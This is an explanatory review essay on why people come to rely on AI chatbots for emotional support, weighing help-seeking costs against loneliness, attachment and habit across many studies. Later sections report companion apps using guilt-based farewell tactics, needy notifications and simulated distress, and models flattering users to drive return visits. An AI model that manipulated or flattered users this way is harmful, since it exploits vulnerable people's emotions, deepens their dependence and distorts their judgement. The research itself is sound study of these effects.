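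Part of the gap between users' stated motives and what happens in their sessions may arise because a few talkative users can account for many sessions. Romantic role play appeared in 68.0% of sessions, so some of the support may have been part of a story. Even so, people who come to Character.AI for fun evidently often get support there too, so a person's stated motive is a poor guide to whether they could come to rely on it emotionally.

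Participants also answered six questions about their well-being. Those who named companionship as their main motive reported lower well-being than other users who used chatbots equally intensively (β = −0.48). The difference was larger among heavy users because each standard deviation of extra intensity was associated with a rise of 0.30 in well-being among people with other motives, but with almost no change among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01).

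More worryingly, companionship users who were more willing to tell chatbots about themselves reported lower well-being, by 0.30 for each standard deviation. But many of the most revealing conversations were about emotional distress (60.8%) or suicidal thoughts (18.0%), so the link may exist because people in greater trouble had more to tell.

In the study's regression, more intense use went with higher well-being, and the increase was larger for people with fewer confidants. It was 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average number of confidants and only 0.14 for someone with more confidants than average. People with few confidants reported lower well-being overall than people with many, but the gap was smaller among heavy users than among light users. The link between companionship use and well-being was about the same whatever the size of a person's network. The press summary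 from Stanford University does not match these results, because it links intense use by people with small networks to poor well-being. It also says that users with small networks felt lonelier after seeking support, but a one-time survey cannot establish that.

This result doesn't show that heavy use protects isolated people. The intensity scale included questions about emotional connection to chatbots, so people who were pleased with their chatbots counted as heavier users. In the smaller group who donated chats, intensity had no reliable link with well-being (β = −0.08, p = .43).

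Users with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main motive, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation, but they didn't use chatbots more intensively. Even the link with motive is hard to attribute to loneliness, because the survey asked how many relatives and friends people felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. A man who has ten friends but would dread confiding in any of them would score as isolated. The apparent effect of loneliness could therefore include an effect of help-seeking costs.

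### Does loneliness come before or after use?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, participants were asked in four surveys how often they had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, including companionship, regular conversation and advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some such use.

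Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but more use no longer predicted feeling less connected.

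The researchers measured isolation with a single question, and a bad week can easily affect one answer. The broader measure is more stable, so it may be slower to pick up a real change. In an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Elizabeth Dunn calls the possible effect of chatbots on loneliness the more surprising and important finding. That finding is also the less certain one, and the researchers describe their analyses as exploratory.

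Breakups often remove a person's closest confidant. In one study, people felt less connected four months after a breakup, but they didn't use chatbots more. Perhaps they talked to friends instead, as people who find it easy to ask for help would. The study didn't measure how hard people found it to ask for help, or whether they had trouble cutting down on chatbots. It supports the idea that loneliness is a reason people turn to AI, but doesn't show whether loneliness leads to over-reliance.

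In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered the year before and the year after people first posted in Reddit forums about Replika. They matched 1,984 Replika users with Reddit users who had similar earlier activity and language. Some of the comparison users had posted in forums about general chatbots, some in forums about voice assistants, and some in neither. The researchers then used software to identify posts that expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

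The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than in the three comparison groups. The share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with other people.

These changes may have causes other than Replika. Matching people on what they wrote earlier doesn't account for a bereavement or breakup in the month they downloaded the app, and several interviewees had turned to AI companions at such times. Someone's first post also doesn't show when they started using Replika. People may join a forum because they are unhappy, and their posts there about their companion probably mention loneliness more than posts about films do. Yuan and colleagues also note that many users were distressed when Replika abruptly removed erotic role play, which would be an effect of losing a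 companion, not of having one.

### Could AI raise the cost of asking people?

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, partly to explain the increase in lonely language. They suggest that because a companion is always available and takes little effort, human relationships come to feel demanding by comparison. In *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Talayeh Aledavood of Aalto University says that AI "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships" and that people eventually stop reaching out.

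If she is right, high costs are a result of using AI as well as a reason for it. In the worked example, the woman would have messaged her friend if she'd had no chatbot. If months of easy conversations with AI make messaging the friend feel costlier by 2, the balance falls from 1 to −1, and she tells nobody on a night when the app is down. A researcher who first met her at this point would find someone who dreads asking friends and uses AI every evening, and might wrongly conclude that the dread came first.

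The interviews are weak evidence for this. The researchers didn't measure perceived cost, and their quotations about withdrawing from people all come from one young woman. She said that Replika was "enough for me", and that when she tried to put people first she ended up in bed chatting to it. She also complained that it didn't understand her as a real person would, so she seems to have kept using it more for its convenience than its quality. But the obstacle she described was the effort of going out, not fear of looking inadequate.

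In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in an experiment with 592 people. Participants discussed a personal problem with an AI that either agreed with them or stayed neutral, then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the agreeable AI expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18), and felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

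In another of the experiments, 1,364 people either talked to an AI about personal matters every other day for three weeks or did not. By the end, those with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with others. Three weeks may be too short for lower satisfaction to change behaviour, or the difference may be too small to matter.

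The results help explain why people might stop asking friends. A friend who says the sister has a point is more tiring than a chatbot that always agrees. However, the main comparison was between two kinds of AI, so it shows the effect of agreement, not of using a chatbot. Expecting to explain oneself at length is also different from expecting to look weak, so the experiment supports a broad idea of cost better than it supports Nadler's theory.

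Confiding in an AI may encourage reliance more than casual chatting does. Shi and colleagues also followed 981 people who talked to an AI for about five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. The shift could mean that other people had come to seem harder to talk to, or just that AI was better than participants expected.

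### Could practice with AI make people easier to ask?

Easy access to AI could also make it easier to talk to people. One of Yuan and colleagues' interviewees, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, tried out what he wanted to say on a fictional character who resembled her, and found that it helped him organise his thoughts. Others practised before talking to people such as a supervisor at work. Varadarajan and colleagues also list preparing to talk to someone as a possible reason for using AI. A woman who has already worked out how to describe a quarrel has less reason to fear sounding foolish when she calls her friend about it.

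Perry (2026), in *Judgment-Free but Not Risk-Free*, compared 30 people who used AI for personal conversations with 25 who didn't. Among the users, 80% had discussed embarrassing problems with AI, and 57% had later sought professional help for something they first discussed with it. The users were also much more willing than non-users to tell new acquaintances about themselves (d = 1.08).

This is encouraging, but 57% is only 17 of the 30 people, and some of them might have seen a professional anyway. People who talk openly to chatbots may already have been more open. Users who felt safer with AI also reported more help-seeking, with a correlation of 0.51, though with 30 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. If the help-seeking questions included asking the AI itself, part of the correlation would mostly reflect people's tendency to confide where they feel safe.

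Feeling safe with AI was almost uncorrelated with openness towards other people (0.11). Perry suggests that users carry over the practice of saying difficult things, but not the feeling of safety. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that people who felt better understood by the agreeable AI didn't feel better understood by other people.

One plausible reason is that people who fear others' judgement need to find out that others are kinder than expected, and they can't learn this from talking to AI. Participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments learned it by talking to a stranger. Rehearsing with AI probably helps most when they then have the real conversation, but they may never have it if rehearsing leaves them feeling that they have talked enough.

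### Privacy assurances and warnings

If a low cost of asking causes over-reliance, making a chatbot feel safer to confide in should increase over-reliance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, tested something close to this with 768 college students. The students imagined that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and emotions. Some read that it would protect their data. Some read a warning that it was no substitute for therapy or crisis care and that they should contact professionals if severely distressed. Others read both messages or neither.

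| Average on a five-point scale | Neither message | Privacy only | Warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to use the chatbot as a supplement | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| Risk of over-reliance | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

The privacy message made students more willing to use the chatbot but no more likely to expect to over-rely on it. A lower cost of asking may therefore attract users without making each of them more prone to dependence. The warning reduced the expected risk of over-reliance by about 0.6 standard deviations and increased intentions to seek professional help, even though it did not make seeing a counsellor less embarrassing. This suggests that some over-reliance comes from misunderstanding what a chatbot can do.

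Students had just read that they should contact a professional if they were in severe distress when they rated how likely they were to do so, so many may have repeated the advice. They were also calm and imagining a chatbot, whereas a person who has used a real one every night for months may stop noticing the warning. The over-reliance questions covered following AI advice unchecked and delaying professional care, but not trouble cutting down on use or reduced contact with friends.

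### Does comfortable help lead to more asking?

Prediction 5, based on the 1976 stock market experiment, was that people who can comfortably get help from AI feel no pressure to cope alone, so they keep asking.

The claim about repeated asking has some support. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 54.6% of participants chose to continue with the agreeable AI over a neutral and a challenging one, often because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In the three-week experiment, people felt more understood by the agreeable AI over time, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

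Long experiments give less reason to expect dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, by text or voice and for personal or other conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected emotional dependence or problematic use. But everyone had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether having one makes people dependent. In both studies, the researchers told people to use the chatbot, and people who choose to use one may react differently.

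Nobody has tested whether comfortable help from AI makes people try less hard on their own. The closest evidence points slightly the other way, since participants with the agreeable AI were more determined to act on its advice. That advice might have been to call a sister, which would count as coping. Prediction 5 is therefore plausible for return visits but untested for effort, the part that would distinguish it from explanations based on loneliness, access or good advice.

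### How to separate cost from loneliness

Researchers could vary company and the difficulty of asking for help separately among people who already use AI for support. Suppose each participant has a friend who contacts them once a week, but only half of the friends offer to listen to personal problems. Half of each group also joins a walking club where people chat about other things. If loneliness drives heavy AI use, the club should reduce it even among people whose friend never offers to listen. If the difficulty of asking drives it, the offer should reduce it even among people who aren't in the club. Because the friends contact everyone equally often, extra company couldn't explain the effect of the offer.

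To find out whether difficulty confiding in other people leads to AI use or results from it, researchers would have to start with people who have never used AI for support. Participants could rate how hard it would be to confide in three named friends, and half could then receive a companion app for six months. If only the group with the app later rated confiding in the same friends as harder, that would support Aledavood's view. If that group rated it as easier, that would support the idea that AI serves as practice. Naming the friends at the start matters because a general question about how many people someone can talk to wouldn't distinguish a lack of friends from a reluctance to confide in them.

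Both designs would still need a good measure of over-reliance. Researchers could ask users to go without AI for a week and record how they handle each problem. A woman who phones her friend on the second evening can evidently manage without the app. If she needed to talk and her friend would have listened, but she tells nobody all week, she has been going without human help.

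## Where does the theory fail for helpers that are not people?

Nadler's theory is about one person asking another for help. It assumes that the helper chooses to help, that the person in need decides to ask, and that the two can compare themselves with each other and owe each other favours. Each assumption is doubtful when the helper is a chatbot, though some of the problems are easier to fix than others.

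### Does a chatbot count as a helper?

Nadler's definition of helping excludes economic transactions, because the helper must act "without expectation for a contingent or tangible return". It also excludes help that is part of someone's job, because helping must be voluntary. By this definition, a social worker who comforts a client is helping only if they do it outside working hours. Someone who helps in order to feel good or gain prestige still counts, because those returns are intangible.

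A commercial chatbot arguably meets neither condition. It replies because a company built it to, and the company expects money or attention in return. On a strict reading, the theory does not cover companion AI.

But a strict reading of Nadler's definition would also exclude therapists, who comfort people for a living, even though many people are ashamed to see one. Help can threaten people even when no helper is present. The women in Tessler and Schwartz's experiment could only consult a set of guidelines, yet self-esteem still affected who did so when the task was ego-central. Nadler's definition describes a whole field of research, including why people give help, but the costs of needing help depend on how the person in need sees the situation. The theory could therefore still cover anyone who sees a chatbot as a helper.

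This defence is only useful if researchers can find out how users see the machine. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured this in a randomised trial of 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and seek a relationship, and others act cold and formal. On average, participants saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, but the warm versions moved their ratings about 14 percentage points towards "friend" compared with the cold ones. The theory should fit people at the "friend" end of the scale best, and asking users for this rating could identify them before anyone measures how threatened they feel.

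### Stumbling into emotional support

In the worked example, the woman compares her friend with the AI and picks one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that AI support usually begins without such a decision.

Shi and colleagues argue that support first arises by accident, while people use AI for something else. Someone who wants help with a tense email complains about the colleague who will receive it, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor reveals how frightened they are. The AI responds with sympathy or suggests a way to cope, and the user tells it more. The researchers compare this to a friendship at work, which starts with a shared task and deepens when one person mentions something private.

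The second part is path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones easier and others harder. A good experience raises people's opinion of AI as a source of support, so they turn to it again and to other people less. Shi and colleagues expect this effect to be stronger with AI than with a friend, because AI is always available and never tired, and because companies profit when users come back.

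The evidence that support arises by accident is mostly indirect. Shi and colleagues cite company reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, a small share of a huge number of interactions. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for company or support in the year before the trial. Most had used a general chatbot (68%), and few had used one designed for companionship (5%). Heavy users of AI were about 11 times as likely as others to have sought company or support from it. This is consistent with support growing out of other uses, but people who like AI may also deliberately use it for everything.

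People's own accounts provide more direct evidence. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Members often described relationships that grew out of creative or practical work, and stressed that they had not sought one. One had opened a ChatGPT account only "to see what all the fuss was about". Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees gave similar accounts. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that, among Character.AI users whose main reason for using chatbots was not companionship, 46.8% still described their chatbot in companionship terms.

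The Reddit stories may partly reflect how members want to be seen. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the stories let members appear as sensible people who happened to find love, and several members insisted that they weren't lonely. This motive fits Nadler's theory rather well, since people who are ashamed to seek support from AI can avoid admitting that they needed it by saying they stumbled into it.

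Shi and colleagues rely on the 28-day study of 981 people for evidence of path dependence. Participants said before and after the study whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Anything the participant liked | −5.4% | +9.5% |
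| Not personal | Very little | Very little |

The participants who could talk about anything most resemble users who come to AI support without seeking it, because the personal group was told to confide. The result for non-personal topics suggests that working with AI on tasks doesn't change preferences by itself. The study also measured stated preferences, which may not match whom people actually confide in.

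The theory has always covered help that people didn't ask for, so it could still apply when someone never feels that they are asking, even though they may see no downside to weigh. The 1982 model treats an offer as less threatening than a request, which would make sympathy offered in the middle of an email especially unthreatening. Harari and Amir's workers did find unrequested help more threatening, but they were imagining a presentation for a client, where an offer of help could imply that their work wasn't good enough.

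The theory has more trouble explaining who starts using AI for support by accident. The cost hypothesis predicts that people who dread asking others will use AI for support most, whereas accidental support should be most common among people who use AI a lot for other things. Both could be true at different stages. Work might introduce people to AI, and how much they dread asking friends might then influence who keeps confiding in it. Shi and colleagues themselves mention embarrassment, judgement and fear of burdening others as reasons AI feels safer.

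They also propose that chatbots notify users when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. This would make a good experiment. If people keep talking partly because they don't feel they are asking for help, the notice should lead some of them to stop, especially those who find it hardest to ask.

### Can a machine outrank or reject its user?

In Nadler's account, giving help raises the helper's prestige, and depending on others is a mark of lower status. A chatbot has no place among the woman's friends, so it can't gain prestige with them by comforting her. But she can still compare herself with other people, and she may feel inferior if she thinks everyone else writes their own apologies. Some users are already ashamed of needing AI for comfort. The theory can account for this change, because the comparison was always about what needing help implies.

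Whether people care about a machine's opinion is a separate issue. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 801 people imagined being in a dispute in which most outsiders thought they were in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Participants whose reply took their side felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. Whether they thought a person or an AI had written it made no significant difference.

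People can evidently let a machine's opinion affect how they judge their own behaviour, but that doesn't mean they fear its disapproval. A driver can follow a satnav's directions without worrying about being judged by it.

Some evidence suggests that rejection by a machine can hurt. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to the AI at the end of the trial. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. One member of the Reddit community wrote that they couldn't stop crying after their AI husband of ten months rejected them for the first time.

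A bond with AI could bring back some of the risk that made people prefer it to a friend. Four weeks with a warm AI rather than a cold one made AI seem more conscious to participants, by 11 percentage points. Jin and colleagues argue that people feel less embarrassed in front of a chatbot because they don't think it has a mind. If so, long-term users who come to believe it has one may start to hide things from it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

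### What people lose when they owe nothing

Owing a friend a favour is uncomfortable, but it is also part of friendship. Shi and colleagues argue that people form and deepen relationships by sharing emotions and seeking support. If the woman calls her friend about the quarrel, the friend learns that the woman trusts her and may find it easier to call with her own troubles, whereas telling a chatbot does nothing for the friendship.

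The worked example left this benefit out. Messaging the friend had a balance of 1 and messaging the AI had a balance of 4. Suppose confiding in the friend also strengthens the friendship, and that this is worth 4 (another invented number). The friend's balance rises to 5 and she becomes the better choice. But at midnight, the embarrassment of asking is immediate, and the woman may not think about the future of the friendship. She could then choose the AI every time and end up with a weaker friendship than she wanted.

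The theory can accommodate this by counting closeness as a reason to ask, as Nadler's account of the need to belong already does. It is harder to show that AI users lose anything. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. In another study, students who used a wellness-oriented AI for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students who didn't. Interviewees in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) were relieved that they could meet their emotional needs without burdening friends or family, but one had stopped joining calls with friends.

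Some users do feel that they owe a machine something. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared chat logs. Participants described feeling obliged to look after their companions. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, even after she repeatedly swore that she did. When another participant complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

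In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas uses the term "caregiving capture" for the way an app that simulates distress appeals to people's urge to care for someone vulnerable. A user who leaves the app gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. This feeling of responsibility differs somewhat from indebtedness, since parents feel responsible for a baby without owing it favours.

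Nadler's approach may still help explain why it works. In the study that the British Psychological Society described, people who had received help became more confident when they then helped someone else. Comforting a needy companion might likewise make depending on it feel less one-sided, and so more comfortable than depending on a companion that only gives care. Chen and Hiniker's sample can't be used to estimate how common this is, because they recruited participants from online communities and contacted some who had posted publicly about their AI relationships.

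### Can design bring users back?

In the theory, use starts with a person who has a problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment* and the experiments on farewells both treat messages chosen to keep people talking as a separate cause of use. A friend can also offer help, but a company can test which messages work on millions of people.

Some products contact the user first. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants got notifications from her companion while she was visiting her boyfriend, including one that read "I could be better." Another had planned to delete her app after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision.

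*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that popular companion apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with a manipulative tactic to stop the user leaving, such as making the user feel guilty. GPT-4o played the user in these tests, chatting briefly with each companion before saying goodbye. In experiments with real people, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase. Some people evidently stayed to find out what the companion would say next, and others may have stayed to object. The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app, as reactance theory would predict.

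Flattery seems to encourage return visits as well as longer conversations. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also had 800 people discuss a real conflict with an AI that either took their side or didn't. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants whose AI took their side rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

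Warmth has a similar effect over a longer period. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants who had used a warm version of an AI were about 6 percentage points more interested in future AI companionship after four weeks than those who had used a cold one. A single conversation made no difference a month later. The effect was strongest for moderately warm versions, and extreme warmth put people off.

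Memory matters less than one might expect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the AI access to past chats had mostly no effect, although participants clearly noticed it. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit memory between emotional conversations because they think it speeds up attachment. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought her companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm versions seemed more personalised even to people whose AI had no memory of them, so warmth may create much of the feeling that people attribute to memory.

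These experiments measured whether people intended to return, and Kirk and colleagues' participants had already agreed to chat every weekday. Companies have better data on whether users return. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the share of users who came back each day and week became a key measure of success for ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced that it had withdrawn an update that was "overly flattering or agreeable" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

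The threat-to-self-esteem model can explain flattery, because it predicts that people will seek help again if it makes them feel good about themselves. It can't explain the case of a person who was having a pleasant evening until a companion app sent her a notification. She had no problem before then, so she wasn't deciding whom to ask for help.

### Losing privacy or a companion

A friend may gossip, but a companion AI can keep a searchable record of every conversation. Lyman and colleagues note that identity thieves can obtain data from AI systems, and that AI can infer facts people never disclosed, such as their sexual orientation.

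Part of this cost fits the theory. If the woman fears that her sister will one day read the chat, she fears looking bad in front of another person, though later than if she had told her friend. Fear of fraud is different because it has nothing to do with seeming inadequate. The theory could count it as another cost, but Nadler's research gives no reason to expect that people with high self-esteem, or people with an ego-central problem, would worry about it more.

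People may also give little weight to privacy once they are talking to an AI. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information with the AI at 68 out of 100 on average, compared with 42 to 50 for other signs of attachment. However, the study was supervised, so participants may have trusted the researchers to protect them.

Users can also lose the companion itself. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes relationships that end because of updates, safety measures or the closure of a platform. Human helpers also move away or die, but a company can change every user's companion on the same day.

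*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two chatbot changes. Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, and ChatGPT moved to GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Reddit users are probably more devoted to these products than most people, and a distressed post doesn't establish that its author has a mental health condition.

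Such losses are arguably no problem for a theory of asking, because people can't be put off by a loss they don't foresee. The loss is a consequence of relying on AI, and it deters only those who expect it to happen again from asking. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the grief.

### What attachment explains better

Most of the problems so far can be fixed by revising the theory. Researchers can measure how users see the helper, treat accidental support as unrequested help, count closeness as a benefit, and add fear of exposure to the help-seeking costs. The theory is less able to explain why people grieve for a particular chatbot, respond to a prompt when nothing is wrong, or keep using a chatbot when they enjoy it less.

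People don't use AI only because it is easy to ask. If they did, any private and capable chatbot would do, but many users wanted GPT-4o back even though GPT-5 was no harder to ask. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of 1,482 posts from a campaign to save GPT-4o, in which users seemed to mourn it as they would a friend. OpenAI restored the model for a time before scheduling its final shutdown for February 2026.

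Attachment theory predicts this, because an attachment is a bond with a particular partner, and others can't simply take that partner's place. De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they used, though less than a pet. The protests over ChatGPT could instead be about perceived quality, since GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less flattering, but people don't usually describe a drop in quality as bereavement.

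Grief is only one sign of attachment. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that researchers can't infer attachment from heavy use alone. De Freitas believes AI companions meet all four criteria for attachment, but concedes that the evidence is most tentative for one of them, giving users the confidence to explore.

De Freitas also makes a prediction that distinguishes caregiving from attachment and help-seeking costs. If users replace human contact because they feel responsible for the AI, guilt about leaving it should be linked to seeing less of other people, even among equally attached users. Cost theory doesn't predict this link, because feeling guilty towards a companion doesn't make it harder to ask a friend for help.

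Attachment is a poor explanation for why people first turn to an AI. The people who preferred to explain an embarrassing debt to an AI had no bond with it, and neither did the shoppers who chose a chatbot pharmacy for a diarrhoea remedy. Help-seeking costs explain both choices much better.

### What habit explains better

A habit is something people do in response to a familiar cue, such as getting into bed, without weighing whether to do it. Some interviewees in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* had built AI companions into their daily routines, and one chatted from waking until falling asleep. This person probably did not compare the AI with a friend before every message.

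Habit may also explain why people continue when they get less out of it. In the worked example, the AI's balance falls if its benefit falls, so the woman should use it less. But researchers who study dependence distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and people can still want to repeat an experience they like less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this in their trial. Participants found the warm versions 11 percentage points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, they became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the warm versions. Four weeks of warm AI did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

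For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Some people's ratings would diverge this way by chance, so comparing groups is more informative than this figure alone. The pattern appeared in about 4 more people per 100 with warm versions of the AI than with cold ones, and in about 9 more per 100 when the AI was warm and the conversations were also about emotional topics.

Even so, this is weak evidence for habit in particular. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, which is also a sign of attachment. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI. The trial also couldn't show whether anyone kept opening the app out of routine, because everyone had to follow a schedule.

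Habit explains little about why a person started using AI or why they chose it for one problem and a friend for another. Its clearest prediction is about ordinary days. If the woman has a habit, she will open the app at midnight even after a good day and even if her friend is awake. If she is attached to her companion, she will look for it when she is upset and be dissatisfied with a substitute. If she is avoiding the cost of asking, she will use any chatbot for the quarrel with her sister but tell her friend about a delayed train.
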